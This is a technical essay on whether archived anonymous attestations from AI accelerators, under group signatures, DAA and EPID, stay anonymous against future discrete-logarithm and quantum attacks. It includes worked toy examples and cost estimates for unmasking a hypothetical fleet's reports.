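# Long-term anonymity of archived AI chip attestations against future cryptanalysis

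## What is an anonymous chip attestation, and why would an old one matter?

In remote attestation, a computer chip sends someone signed evidence of what it is and what software it runs. Cloud customers use it to check that a rented processor is genuine and runs the firmware its maker published. Makers of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, now build it into their products, and AI governance researchers have proposed using it to check whether the chips' owners comply with regulations or treaties. An anonymous attestation gives the same evidence but hides which chip signed it. In one version, a designated authority keeps a key that can reveal the signer when there is cause.

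A verifier checks an attestation report once, but copies of the report may remain in storage for decades. If someone later breaks the mathematics behind the signature, or the authority's key leaks, anyone holding a copy can find out which chip reported what on which day, even if the signature was secure when the chip made it.

### How an accelerator attests today

The best-documented case is NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (graphics processors, now the most common AI accelerators). *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), which pieced together the largely undocumented system, describes the procedure. NVIDIA fuses a secret identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for that key. When the GPU starts, its boot code loads and authenticates the firmware and takes measurements, which are cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of firmware and settings. The GPU then derives a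 second key pair, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key.

The verifier, the party that wants the evidence, collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It replaces the root with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver that delivered the chain, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the others. Then it fetches the report, which is signed with the attestation key and contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Finally, it compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for those versions. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

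These attestations are not anonymous, because both the signature and the contents identify the chip. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that the verifier trusts the signature because the vendor has certified that the key belongs only to that chip. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in the company's attestation results, includes a "universal entity ID", the hardware model, and the driver and firmware versions. An optional field lists the unique physical interfaces between the GPU and the switches that connect it to neighbouring GPUs. AMD publishes less. The datasheet for its MI350X accelerator lists "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" and says only that this verifies the GPU's authenticity. DICE is an industry standard under which a device derives its keys from its own secret, so AMD's reports very probably identify single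 chips as well.

NVIDIA already offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that routinely collects attestations from whole fleets of GPUs. A software agent collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to NVIDIA's verification service daily or on demand. Attestation covers the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, an Outlook Business article relaying a Reuters report, describes a related tool that combines attestation data with network delays to estimate which country a GPU is in.

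Governance researchers want the chips to report more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses reports on how much computation was used, which chips form a cluster and where they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers chips that log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. Both groups worry that such reporting could be misused. O’Gara and colleagues name government surveillance and the loss of trade secrets as risks, and Baker and colleagues add that unrestrained verification could centralise information and power.

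Anonymous reports under a group signature would answer part of that worry. They are a proposal. No known AI chip fleet uses them.

### Group signatures and who holds which key

A group signature proves that some member of a group signed a message without showing which one. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced the idea in 1991, and *Foundations of Group Signatures*, by Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, gave it a formal definition in 2003. The whole group shares one public key, and each member has its own secret signing key. Anyone with the public key can run the verification algorithm, which returns only yes or no. A group manager holds another secret key, which the opening algorithm uses to identify who signed.

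For chips, it makes sense to split the manager's work between an *issuer* and an *opener*. The issuer, most likely the manufacturer, admits chips to the group, gives each its credential, and keeps a *membership table* of which credential went to which chip. The opener, perhaps a regulator or a treaty body, holds the *opening key*. The verifier needs neither the table nor the key. Opening a report identifies a member of the group, and linking that member to a serial number and an owner requires the membership table and the manufacturer's sales records.

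Bellare and colleagues define anonymity through a game. An attacker names two members, i₀ and i₁, and a message, receives a signature on that message by one of the two, and has to guess which. The attacker's advantage is

Pr[guess i₁ | i₁ signed] − Pr[guess i₁ | i₀ signed],

and the scheme is "fully anonymous" if this difference is negligible for every attacker whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length. The attacker is otherwise a strong one. It holds the secret signing keys of all members and can have the manager open any signature except the one in question, so in a scheme that meets the definition a thief who extracts a chip's signing key still cannot pick out that chip's old reports.

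The polynomial limit matters more for an archive, because the definition gives no assurance against someone who later has a much better algorithm or a different kind of computer. The danger is clear in the construction that Bellare and colleagues use to show that such schemes exist, where every signature contains the signer's identity in encrypted form. A member signs the message in the ordinary way, encrypts that signature and its own identity under the manager's public key, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the verifier that the encrypted part is valid and reveals nothing else.

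The companion property, traceability, requires that members who pool their secret keys cannot forge a signature that fails to open, or that opens to someone outside their coalition, even if they have stolen the opening key.

### Direct Anonymous Attestation and EPID

Anonymous attestation has a long history outside AI. In 2004, Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of HP proposed Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers. According to *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, the industry body behind the TPM wrote DAA into its standard, and manufacturers have since put it into millions of chips. The first version used RSA arithmetic, and the later TPM 2.0 standard moved to elliptic curves, which are faster.

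Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), by Brickell and Jiangtao Li, is a closely related scheme that also uses elliptic curves but adds a new way to expel chips from the group. If a chip misbehaves, the issuer can put one of its signatures on a revocation list. Each time a chip signs, it must then prove that it made none of the signatures on the list, which the expelled chip cannot do. Intel built EPID keys into its chipsets from 2008 and announced in 2016 that it had distributed more than 4.5 billion of them. Film services used the keys to check a player's hardware before streaming, and SGX, Intel's technology for running programs in a sealed-off part of the processor, used them for attestation.

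Neither scheme has a general opener, meaning a party that can identify the signer of any signature. EPID's only roles are issuer, member and verifier. According to Intel's documentation, a signature carries no information about which private key made it, and a verifier cannot tell whether two signatures came from the same member. The issuer destroys its copies of the members' keys once the chips have them, and it can ban a device without learning which one it is.

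This arrangement works well for a company that sells laptops, but an inspector who finds a report of forbidden activity wants to know whose chip sent it. Proposals for AI chips would therefore add an opener, a party who can use a secret key to identify the chip. Somebody must guard that key for as long as the archive lasts. EPID's billions of keys are good evidence that anonymous attestation can work at scale, but nobody running EPID has had to guard an opener's key.

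Intel has also moved away from EPID. According to its *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*, Intel closed that service on 2 April 2025, and its more recent products support only attestation with ECDSA, an ordinary elliptic-curve signature without group anonymity. Intel said it wanted to concentrate on newer products and did not mention any weakness in EPID.

### Why anonymity has to last longer than unforgeability

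A signature must resist forgery only while someone relies on it. Suppose a verifier accepts a report in March 2027 and someone breaks the signature scheme in 2040. The forger can then produce any number of reports, but the verifier will have long since stopped accepting that key, and a new scheme will protect the chips then in service. The one exception is that anyone who wants to use the old archive as evidence in 2040 will need separate proof that the reports date from 2027, such as a hash of the archive deposited with a third party in 2027.

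An attestation's anonymity has to hold until the last copy is gone or nobody cares what it would reveal. A copy made in March 2027 already contains everything an attacker in 2040 would need. Switching to a new scheme protects only new attestations, and nobody can recall the copies already sent out. Encryption has the same problem, since an eavesdropper can store an encrypted message now and read it once better computers exist.

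Attackers could once link old signatures to the TPM that made them without breaking the underlying mathematics. Camenisch and colleagues define *forward anonymity* as the guarantee that an honest machine's signatures stay anonymous even if an attacker later takes over the machine. The TPM 2.0 standard at the time did not provide it. Each anonymous signature contained a random value and the result of combining that value with the TPM's secret key. An attacker in control of the host computer could take the random value from an old signature, have the TPM combine it with its secret key again, and compare the two results. A match meant that this TPM had made the signature. Camenisch and colleagues proposed changes to the TPM's commands, and the standards body had adopted some of them by the time the paper appeared.

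### What late unmasking would reveal, and to whom

In a hypothetical fleet, 100,000 accelerators with several owners form one group. From January 2027, each chip sends one group-signed report a day for six years, or about 219 million reports in total. Each report contains the hardware model, the firmware measurements and a summary of the day's activity.

The attestation must reveal little else, because a single field like NVIDIA's entity ID would make the group signature pointless. The nonce, a fresh random number that the verifier sends to stop anyone from passing off an old report as new, might do the same. If each chip gets its own nonce and the verifier logs the network address it sent each one to, the log identifies the sender regardless of what the signature hides.

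Even with its anonymity intact, the archive shows how many chips in the whole fleet were busy on a given day, but it conceals how the chips are divided among owners. *Linking*, which means finding that two reports came from the same chip without learning which chip, would remove much of that concealment. It would sort the 219 million reports into 100,000 histories of about 2,190 days each. Histories that start on the same date, change firmware together and go from idle to full load on the same day probably belong to one cluster. If 8,000 chips spent 90 days on a training run, their 720,000 reports would be about a third of one per cent of the archive, and linking would reveal the run's size, its first and last days and its interruptions. A press release about the opening of a data centre might then be enough to identify the cluster's owner.

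*Unmasking* identifies the chip that produced an attestation. Combined with the membership table and sales records, it also shows who owns the chip, how many chips each owner has and, if the reports or delivery records mention places, where the chips are.

How much of this an attacker can learn depends on what else they have. An outsider with a stolen copy has the reports and the group's public key, but must break the scheme or obtain the opening key before the copy is useful. Even then, the outsider may lack the membership table and have to rely on linked histories and guesses. The organisation that keeps the records has a large advantage, and restricting access to the archive does not protect against it. It obtained the reports lawfully, may have logged when and from where each one arrived, and has the membership table if it is also the issuer.

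A rival state would be the richest and most patient attacker, and it might not need to steal anything, because it could be the verifier. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, plans for an agreement between adversaries. In its worst case, the verifier is a hostile government working with its own companies to extract the other side's secrets. The verifier receives only signed hashes, while the inspected party stores the underlying evidence, which can tie each run of a model to particular hardware at a particular time. The verifier may later demand a random sample of that evidence. Cankaya's hashes are not group signatures, but the design shows why archives would exist, because the verifier can't check past runs unless someone has kept the records.

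### Does old chip data keep its value?

One reasonable objection is that these reports will no longer matter by the time anyone can break their anonymity. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its launch, or later if growth in installed computing power slows. If the invented fleet's chips were new in January 2027, they would drop out of frontier work between late 2029 and the end of 2030, and the last two or three years of reports would describe outdated hardware. By 2040 the chips would be scrap. A competitor would gain little from learning which firmware a rival ran in 2028, so the objection is probably right for most commercial reports.

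An old report is more likely to matter if it reveals what the chip's owner did. Buildings and power connections outlast the chips inside them, and Petrie and Aarne expect that AI development after 2030 may still use the hardware and infrastructure from the current building boom. A government that hid a military training run from its treaty partners in 2029 would still want it hidden in 2045, and the partners would still want to know about it. O'Gara and colleagues point to evidence that AI chips have reached export-controlled countries in large numbers. If a diverted chip's reports were unmasked, they could help show when it changed hands and who had it before, which might interest a prosecutor well after the chip had stopped working. Six years of daily activity would also let a competitor reconstruct how a company divided its computing power between training new models and serving customers,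 and that division may change more slowly than the hardware.

How much such histories would be worth is a matter of judgement and surely differs between a cloud provider and a defence ministry. But the owner cannot tell in 2027 which of the 219 million reports someone will want to read in 2045. They all carry the same kind of signature, so its anonymity has to last until even the few reports that stay sensitive longest no longer need it.

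## What would a break of pairing-based signatures reveal?

The anonymous attestation schemes closest to everyday use depend on the *discrete logarithm* problem: given two elements u and h of a suitable group, find the exponent x for which u^x = h. Raising u to a known power takes a fraction of a millisecond. Ordinary computers can't feasibly find x from u and h at the group sizes in use, but a large quantum computer could.

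An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms would learn different things from an archive depending on the scheme. In the group signature scheme that EPID builds on, the attacker can open every report ever signed under the same public key by computing two logarithms. In DAA and EPID, the attacker must compute one logarithm for each chip, and whether the result can be traced to a named chip depends on how the chip enrolled.

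### How the 2004 group signature hides a chip

Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, in *Short Group Signatures*, presented their scheme in 2004 with two uses in mind: attestation by PCs, and safety messages between cars, which had to carry a signature of less than 250 bytes. The scheme uses a *pairing*, a map e that takes one element from each of two elliptic-curve groups and returns an element of a third group, with

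e(P^a, Q^b) = e(P, Q)^(ab).

A pairing lets a verifier check a relation between exponents that it cannot see.

The issuer holds a secret number γ and publishes w = g₂^γ, where g₁ and g₂ are fixed public elements. To admit a chip, it picks a random number s and computes

A = g₁^(1/(γ+s)).

The pair (A, s) is the chip's signing key, and A is its credential. Anyone who sees the pair can confirm it is genuine by checking that e(A, w·g₂^s) = e(g₁, g₂), but making a new pair without γ is believed to be infeasible.

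If a chip showed A in every report, anyone could recognise it, so it encrypts A for the opener. The public key contains three more elements, u, v and h, and the opening key consists of two numbers x₁ and x₂ for which u^x₁ = v^x₂ = h. For each report the chip picks fresh random numbers a and b and computes

T₁ = u^a, T₂ = v^b, T₃ = A·h^(a+b).

It then adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted A belongs to a valid signing key, and ties the proof to the message. The whole signature takes 192 bytes at the paper's key size. The signatures on the 219 million reports in the hypothetical archive would therefore fill about 42 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

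The opener removes the mask by computing

A = T₃ / (T₁^x₁ · T₂^x₂).

This works because T₁^x₁ = u^(a·x₁) = h^a and, in the same way, T₂^x₂ = h^b. Dividing T₃ by both leaves A.

The older ElGamal encryption would need only one exponent, but it can fail in groups with a pairing. An ElGamal ciphertext of A has the form (g^r, A·y^r), where y is the public key. If the pairing accepts two elements of the same group, anyone can divide a candidate credential out of the second part and use the pairing to test whether the result is y^r. A verifier with a list of credentials could then match reports to them as soon as the reports arrived. Boneh and colleagues introduced their two-exponent encryption to prevent this.

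The anonymity proof by Boneh and colleagues lets the attacker hold every chip's signing key, as the definition by Bellare and colleagues does. Unlike that definition, it does not let the attacker see the results of opening other reports. Boneh and colleagues call this restriction reasonable because operators will probably carefully control who can open reports.

### Two logarithms open the whole archive

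The numbers x₁ and x₂ are the discrete logarithms of h with respect to u and v, and all three elements are in the public key. An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can therefore recover the opening key with two computations on the public key, without using any reports. The attacker can confirm the result by checking that u^x₁ and v^x₂ both equal h.

This toy example uses small numbers and keeps only the remainder of each product after division by 23. The public key contains u = 16, v = 6 and h = 2. The opening key is x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, since 16³ and 6⁵ both leave the remainder h = 2. A chip with the credential A = 13 picks a = 2 and b = 6 and sends T₁ = 3, T₂ = 12 and T₃ = 16. For its next report, it picks a = 5 and b = 4 and sends T₁ = 6, T₂ = 8 and T₃ = 9, which have no visible connection with the first three values.

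The attacker computes successive powers of 16 until one leaves 2. They leave 16, 3 and 2, so x₁ is 3. The powers of 6 leave 6, 13, 9, 8 and 2, so x₂ is 5. For the first report, 3³ leaves 4 and 12⁵ leaves 18, and their product leaves 3. Multiplying 3 by 13 leaves 16, so the first report opens to 13. The second report also opens to 13, so the same chip made both.

The toy group has 11 possible exponents, while the group that Boneh and colleagues propose has about 10⁵¹. Only the size of that number stops an outsider from doing the same. Once someone has x₁ and x₂, opening each report takes two exponentiations. If one processor core performs 10,000 exponentiations a second, it can open all 219 million reports in about 12 hours.

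The pairing also gives the attacker a second way to find x₁. Because e(u, g₂)^x₁ = e(h, g₂), the same exponent connects two elements of the pairing's output group, which lies in a finite field, where other algorithms for discrete logarithms apply. Boneh and colleagues rate this as hard as computing a discrete logarithm modulo a 1020-bit prime, or roughly as hard as breaking 1024-bit RSA. A fleet built today would need larger curves, which would make each logarithm harder, but the attacker would still need to compute only two.

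Even a less complete break would let an attacker sort the archive by chip without learning the opening key. The anonymity proof assumes that, given u^a, v^b and a third element, nobody can tell whether the third is h^(a+b) or random. Suppose someone finds a fast test for this but still can't compute logarithms. To compare two reports, the attacker divides the T₁ of one by the T₁ of the other, and does the same with T₂ and T₃. If both reports came from the same chip, A cancels and the three quotients pass the test. Boneh and colleagues proved that the assumption holds against "generic" algorithms, which use only the group operations and the pairing, so such a test would have to exploit something specific to the curves.

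### From a credential to a named chip

The attacker gets A, a random-looking group element, from each report. All of one chip's reports open to the same A, so sorting by A gives the 100,000 six-year histories that linking would produce. But A contains no serial number, owner or location. Boneh and colleagues note that even the legitimate opener can identify a member only if someone has given it the list of credentials.

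The attacker therefore also needs the issuer's membership table. More computing power can't replace it, because the issuer chose s at random and only the issuer's records link A to a serial number. But the table would fit in a single email attachment. With 100,000 credentials of 171 bits each, it takes up about two megabytes plus the serial numbers.

A manufacturer could also accidentally undermine this protection by computing each s from the chip's serial number with a known formula to save storage. An attacker could then compute a third discrete logarithm, of w with respect to g₂, to obtain γ and rebuild the whole table from a list of serial numbers. The published scheme avoids this by choosing s at random, and an implementation should do the same, using real randomness that nobody can regenerate from a stored seed.

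Parts of the table may be exposed in other ways. Someone who buys a scrapped accelerator and extracts its signing key learns that chip's A, which can be used to find all of the chip's old reports once the break occurs. Revocation can also expose A. In Boneh and colleagues' method, the authority expels a chip by publishing its signing key in a slightly altered form from which anyone can compute A. A regulator that expelled a batch of smuggled accelerators would therefore publish the labels needed to find their earlier reports after a break, and any notice that named the batch would reveal which chips those labels belonged to.

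The same revocation method changes the credentials of all the remaining chips, but an attacker who has opened reports from before and after a revocation can still link each chip's old and new credentials. If the expelled chip's number was s₁, which is public, every other chip's credential changes from A to A′ = A^(1/(γ+s₁)). The attacker can compute e(A, g₂) for each old credential and e(A′, w·g₂^s₁) for each new one. The two values are equal exactly when the credentials belong to the same chip. For the hypothetical fleet, this takes about 200,000 pairings, a trivial amount of computation. The elements u, v and h do not change, so the old opening key still works.

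In a variant of the scheme, the chip and issuer create the credential together, and the chip keeps one number secret from the issuer so that the issuer can't sign in the chip's name. The opening calculation still yields A, so the variant doesn't make stored reports more anonymous.

### Pseudonyms in DAA and EPID

DAA and EPID have no opener, so there is no opening key to compute. Their weak point is a pseudonym. Each chip has a secret number f, and each report contains a base B and the value

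K = B^f,

along with a proof that the chip holds a valid credential on the same f. The pseudonym lets a verifier reject reports made with stolen keys. If someone extracts f from a chip and publishes it, the verifier computes B^f for each new report and compares the result with K. With a fresh random B in every report, the values of K appear unrelated to anyone who doesn't know f.

The test works just as well on old reports. Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, acknowledge that a chip whose key is on the revocation list loses anonymity for all its previous signatures, and describe this as an intended penalty. The 2004 group signature protects old reports better, since a stolen signing key does not identify a chip's old reports as long as the opening key is safe.

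An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can recover a chip's secret, f, from one report without a key leak, by computing the logarithm of K with respect to B. To find the chip's other reports, the attacker raises each report's B to the power f and compares the result with that report's K. This takes 219 million exponentiations, or about six hours on the same processor core.

To sort the entire archive, the attacker solves one report, removes all the others by the same chip, and repeats this with one of those left. This takes 100,000 logarithms, one for each chip, and about 11 trillion exponentiations, which would occupy a thousand cores for about two weeks. If each logarithm still took a lot of computation for some years after the first success, the difference between 2 and 100,000 logarithms would give most of the fleet real protection during that time.

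It would protect secrets about large groups of chips much less, because an attacker can learn them from a sample. Suppose the attacker solves one per cent of the logarithms, those of 1,000 reports picked at random. About 80 of the reports will come from the 8,000 chips of the training run, and their matching histories will reveal the run. From their share of the sample, the attacker can estimate the run's size at 8,000 chips, give or take about 1,700. Its existence and size are most of what a rival would want to know about it.

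A verifier can also influence the choice of base. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes how a chip can derive B from a name that the verifier supplies. Two reports from one chip under the same name then have the same K, so anyone can link them without breaking the signature scheme. An AI verifier might well want a new name each day, so that one chip could not file two reports that day and pass for two chips. Reports from different days would remain unlinkable for now, but daily names would help a later attacker. Six years of reports would use only 2,190 bases, so an attacker who found a chip's f could compute its 2,190 pseudonyms and look them up instead of testing every report. If the verifier used a single name for all six years, anyone could link each chip's reports from the start.

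The attacker must also work in a different group for each scheme. Brickell and Li put the pseudonym in a separate elliptic-curve group where linking must be hard, because a usable pairing there would let anyone link two reports. An advance that affected only pairing-friendly curves could therefore expose the 2004 scheme and leave EPID's pseudonyms intact. The original DAA computes its pseudonym using ordinary arithmetic modulo a 1632-bit prime. Factoring the issuer's 2048-bit RSA number would let an attacker forge DAA credentials, but it would not reveal f.

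### Can anyone match f to an enrolled chip?

Someone who knows f can link a chip's reports, as someone who knows A can in the group signature. Whether they can also identify it depends on what the chip sent to the issuer when it joined the group.

In the original DAA, as Camenisch describes it, the chip sends the issuer the same kind of pseudonym it uses in its reports, but with a base derived from the issuer's name. It also sends a second value that hides f behind a random mask, and authenticates this value with its *endorsement key*, a permanent key certified by the chip's manufacturer. The issuer uses the pseudonym to check whether the chip has enrolled before and whether its key is on the list of stolen keys. If the issuer stores the pseudonym with the endorsement key, an attacker who has those records and f can identify the chip by raising the issuer's base to the power f and looking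 up the resulting pseudonym.

The first version of EPID works in nearly the same way. In *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007), the issuer stores the enrolment pseudonym in a database so that it can expel the device later, for example if its owner leaves the group.

The newer elliptic-curve DAA for TPM 2.0 also leaves a record that an attacker could use. Camenisch and colleagues split the secret between the TPM and its host computer, which protects the owner's privacy even if someone has sabotaged the TPM. But during enrolment, the platform sends the issuer a fixed base raised to the combined secret, unmasked, and the TPM authenticates its own share with its endorsement key. An attacker could recover the combined secret by computing one discrete logarithm from a report, then raise the fixed base to that secret and search the issuer's records for the result.

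An attacker can also use these enrolment records to start from a particular chip and find its history, by looking up the chip's enrolment value, taking the logarithm of that value, and searching the archive with the result. Following all 8,000 chips of a known owner would take 8,000 logarithms and no sampling.

The pairing-based EPID of 2010 is different. There, the chip sends the issuer only

C = h₁^f · h₂^y′,

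where h₁ and h₂ are public elements and y′ is a random number that the chip keeps to itself, together with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows both exponents. For every possible f there is exactly one y′ that gives the same C, so the record is equally compatible with every f. Even an issuer with unlimited computing power and perfect records could not tell which enrolled chip has the f it has just recovered from a report. A break would link the reports, and the attacker would then have to identify the owners from the histories themselves.

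A change in the enrolment procedure could remove that protection. Brickell and Li's security proof requires the issuer to enrol chips one after another. A factory would surely prefer to enrol them in parallel, and for that they suggest that the chip could also send f in encrypted form. If the issuer stored the encrypted values, a later attacker would have a new set of records to break. The other technique they mention is somewhat less efficient.

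Factories may skip the protocol. Slides on EPID from NIST, the US standards institute, say only that key issuing "can be blinded". Intel documents a procedure called "bulk provisioning", typically done during manufacturing, in which the issuer gives the device manufacturer complete private keys, including f. Anonymity then depends on whether the issuer and the manufacturer destroy their copies. Anyone with a surviving list of which f went into which chip could immediately link the archived attestations to their chips, without computing any logarithms.

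EL Kassem, Fiolhais and colleagues warn in *A Lattice-based Enhanced Privacy ID* that Intel's deployed scheme will become insecure if a large quantum computer becomes available. An attacker could then certainly link stored reports from the same chip, but identifying the chip's owner would require a surviving key list or some outside clue.

### What computing power cannot recover

Even an attacker with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from several parts of a report. In the 2004 group signature, this applies to the whole proof accompanying T₁, T₂ and T₃. Boneh and colleagues show that a simulator given these three elements and allowed to choose the proof's random challenge can produce a proof with exactly the same distribution, without knowing A, s or the random exponents. The attacker therefore learns nothing from the proof beyond what the three elements already reveal. Those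 elements, however, determine A completely, because only one a fits T₁, only one b fits T₂, and only one A then fits T₃.

EPID hides the credential A better than it hides the secret number f. A report contains A only as T = A·h₂^a with a fresh random a, which fits every possible A equally well, whereas only one f fits B and K. The original DAA masks its credential in a similar way, but the mask is statistical rather than perfect. With the suggested parameters, the distribution of the masked values differs from one independent of the chip by roughly one part in 2⁸⁰. Even summed over 219 million reports, that difference is far too small to be useful to anyone.

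The masks in the RSA-based schemes depend on the issuer forming its public key correctly. If the issuer chose certain public numbers badly, on purpose or by mistake, the masks would not cover all possible credentials and the issuer might be able to link signatures. Both DAA and the first EPID require the issuer to publish a proof that it formed these numbers correctly. Camenisch adds that it could be enough for one representative of the users to check the proof. For an archive, someone should do this before the first chip reports, because a flawed mask can't be fixed once the report is stored.

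Computing power can break the encrypted credential, which the opener needs to find a chip that broke the rules, and the pseudonym, which verifiers need to reject stolen keys. A scheme that left out both could hide the signer from any future computer, but it would lose those two functions.

An AI treaty would probably require adding an opener to DAA or EPID, which brings back the weakness of the 2004 scheme. In one method Camenisch mentions, the chip encrypts its identity under a third party's public key and proves it did so correctly. Whoever broke that one key could open every report, no matter how many logarithms it would have taken to break the pseudonyms. If the encrypted identity were a serial number, the attacker would not need a membership table either. Designers should therefore have the chip encrypt a random label, which is in effect what the credential A is, and keep the list of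 labels elsewhere.

The table below compares the schemes for the hypothetical archive of 219 million reports from 100,000 chips in one group, assuming that DAA and EPID run without an added opener.

| Scheme | Logarithms for the whole archive | What the attacker learns | Other records needed to name the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group signature of Boneh and colleagues | 2 | The credential A behind every report, and so every chip's full history | The membership table |
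| Original DAA | 100,000 | Every chip's f and full history | The issuer's enrolment pseudonyms and endorsement keys |
| First EPID (2007) | 100,000 | Every chip's f and full history | The issuer's enrolment database |
| DAA for TPM 2.0 | 100,000 | Every platform's combined secret and full history | The issuer's enrolment values and endorsement keys |
| Pairing-based EPID, masked enrolment | 100,000 | Every chip's f and full history | Enrolment records don't help; the attacker needs outside clues or an extracted key |
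| Pairing-based EPID, keys made in bulk | 100,000, or none if the key list survives | Every chip's f and full history | A surviving list of which f went into which chip |

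## How soon could pairing-based schemes be broken?

One widely used pairing-friendly curve may be breakable already. On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, warned that today's computers can attack systems built on the curve BN254. The foundation urged users of the privacy tool Tornado Cash to withdraw their money (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Nobody has published a break of the larger pairing-friendly curves. How long they stay secure depends on quantum hardware and on the mathematics of discrete logarithms, where AI systems have begun to find weaknesses that people had missed.

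### Quantum computers

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms efficiently. To find the x for which u^x = h, the machine puts two exponents, a and b, into a superposition of all their possible values and computes u^a · h^b. Because h = u^x, this product equals u^(a+x·b), so it stays the same whenever a rises by x and b falls by 1. A quantum Fourier transform, which picks out repeating patterns, then produces two numbers, c and d, that are random except that d equals x·c up to a multiple of the group's size. Dividing d by c modulo the group's size gives x. In the toy example with u = 16 and h = 2, which has 11 possible exponents, a reading of c = 4 and d = 1 would give x = 3, since 4·3 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11.

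The physical qubits in a quantum computer make frequent errors, so designers combine many of them into each reliable *logical* qubit. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive elementary operation. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) gives Google's estimates for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve. One circuit needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another needs fewer than 1,450 and 70 million. Either would run in a few minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate.

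Seven months earlier, *Brace for impact* (2025) had listed a design of almost the same width (1,193 logical qubits) that needed 22 runs of about a trillion Toffoli gates each. Google's narrower circuit uses roughly 1/12,000 as many gates as one of those runs. Google kept its circuits secret but published a zero-knowledge proof that they work. About two months later, the cryptographer André Schrottenloher openly reproduced them.

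Other designs use far fewer physical qubits but take much longer. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), from the start-up Oratomic, describes machines made of individually trapped atoms. The version that attacks 256-bit curves fastest uses about 26,000 qubits. In September 2026, IonQ, which builds trapped-ion quantum computers, announced a design with 19,397 physical qubits that would take 25.7 days per attempt.

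A slow machine would be little use to a thief who must intercept a payment within minutes, but it would suit an attacker with a stored archive. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* calls this second kind of attack "at-rest". The table below applies the running times from that article and from IonQ to the hypothetical archive, assuming that one machine does all the work and every run succeeds.

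| Design | Physical qubits | One logarithm | Two logarithms (2004 group signature) | 100,000 logarithms (DAA or EPID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | under 500,000 | 18 minutes | 36 minutes | 3.4 years |
| Oratomic, faster version | 26,000 | 10 days | 20 days | 2,700 years |
| IonQ | 19,397 | 25.7 days | 51 days | 7,000 years |
| Oratomic, smaller version | 10,000 | 3 years | 6 years | 300,000 years |

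Any of these machines could open every report signed under the 2004 scheme within a few years. Only Google's could work through all the pseudonyms in a DAA or EPID archive in a useful time. It could also solve a random sample of 1,000 reports, enough to reveal a large training run, in under two weeks, while IonQ's would need 70 years. The first quantum computer able to break a 256-bit curve may well be slow, so DAA and EPID users could stay anonymous some years longer than users of the 2004 scheme.

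The hardware is still far from these requirements. When Physics World compared the designs in 2026, Google's best processor, Willow, had 105 physical qubits. The largest array of trapped atoms held 6,100, but nobody had yet used it for computation. IonQ said in September that it was on track to produce a fault-tolerant machine with 10,000 physical qubits in 2027, and it expects machines large enough for its attack around 2028. Because IonQ sells quantum computers and has reason to be optimistic, 2028 is better treated as the earliest date than as a forecast.

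The qubit counts also don't reliably indicate how much warning there will be. Google's researchers caution against expecting gradual progress, because the field advances by overcoming particular obstacles to scaling. Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, told Physics World that Oratomic's smaller design relies mostly on techniques that laboratories have demonstrated separately, whereas the faster one needs future innovations. Better algorithms and error correction also keep lowering the number of qubits required. Estimates for breaking 2048-bit RSA fell from tens of millions of physical qubits several years ago to a million in 2025, and to 10,000 in March 2026, though a machine of that size would take 120 years.

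These estimates are for ordinary 256-bit curves, but BN254 is about the same size and should take similar quantum resources to attack. The pairing gives a quantum attacker no special advantage, since Shor's algorithm works on the curve directly. Larger pairing-friendly curves take somewhat more resources to attack. *Finesse* (2025), which presents a framework for designing pairing hardware, lists BLS12-381 with 381-bit coordinates and 255-bit exponents. Published tables of quantum resource estimates generally use one length for both, as *Brace for impact* notes, so they don't apply directly to this curve.

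The resources needed to attack BLS12-381 can still be estimated roughly from those for a 256-bit curve. The attack would need about as many curve additions, but the numbers would be about 50% longer. If the number of qubits grows in proportion to that length and the number of gates with its square, the lower-qubit version of Google's circuit would need about 1,800 logical qubits and 200 million Toffoli gates. This increase is small compared with the 20-fold reduction that Google announced in a single paper.

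### The number field sieve

An attacker with ordinary computers can attack a pairing-based scheme on its elliptic curve or in the pairing's finite field. On the curve, the best published methods take about 2^(N/2) steps for an N-bit exponent, or about 2^127 for BN254. In the finite field, the attacker can use a faster method, the number field sieve.

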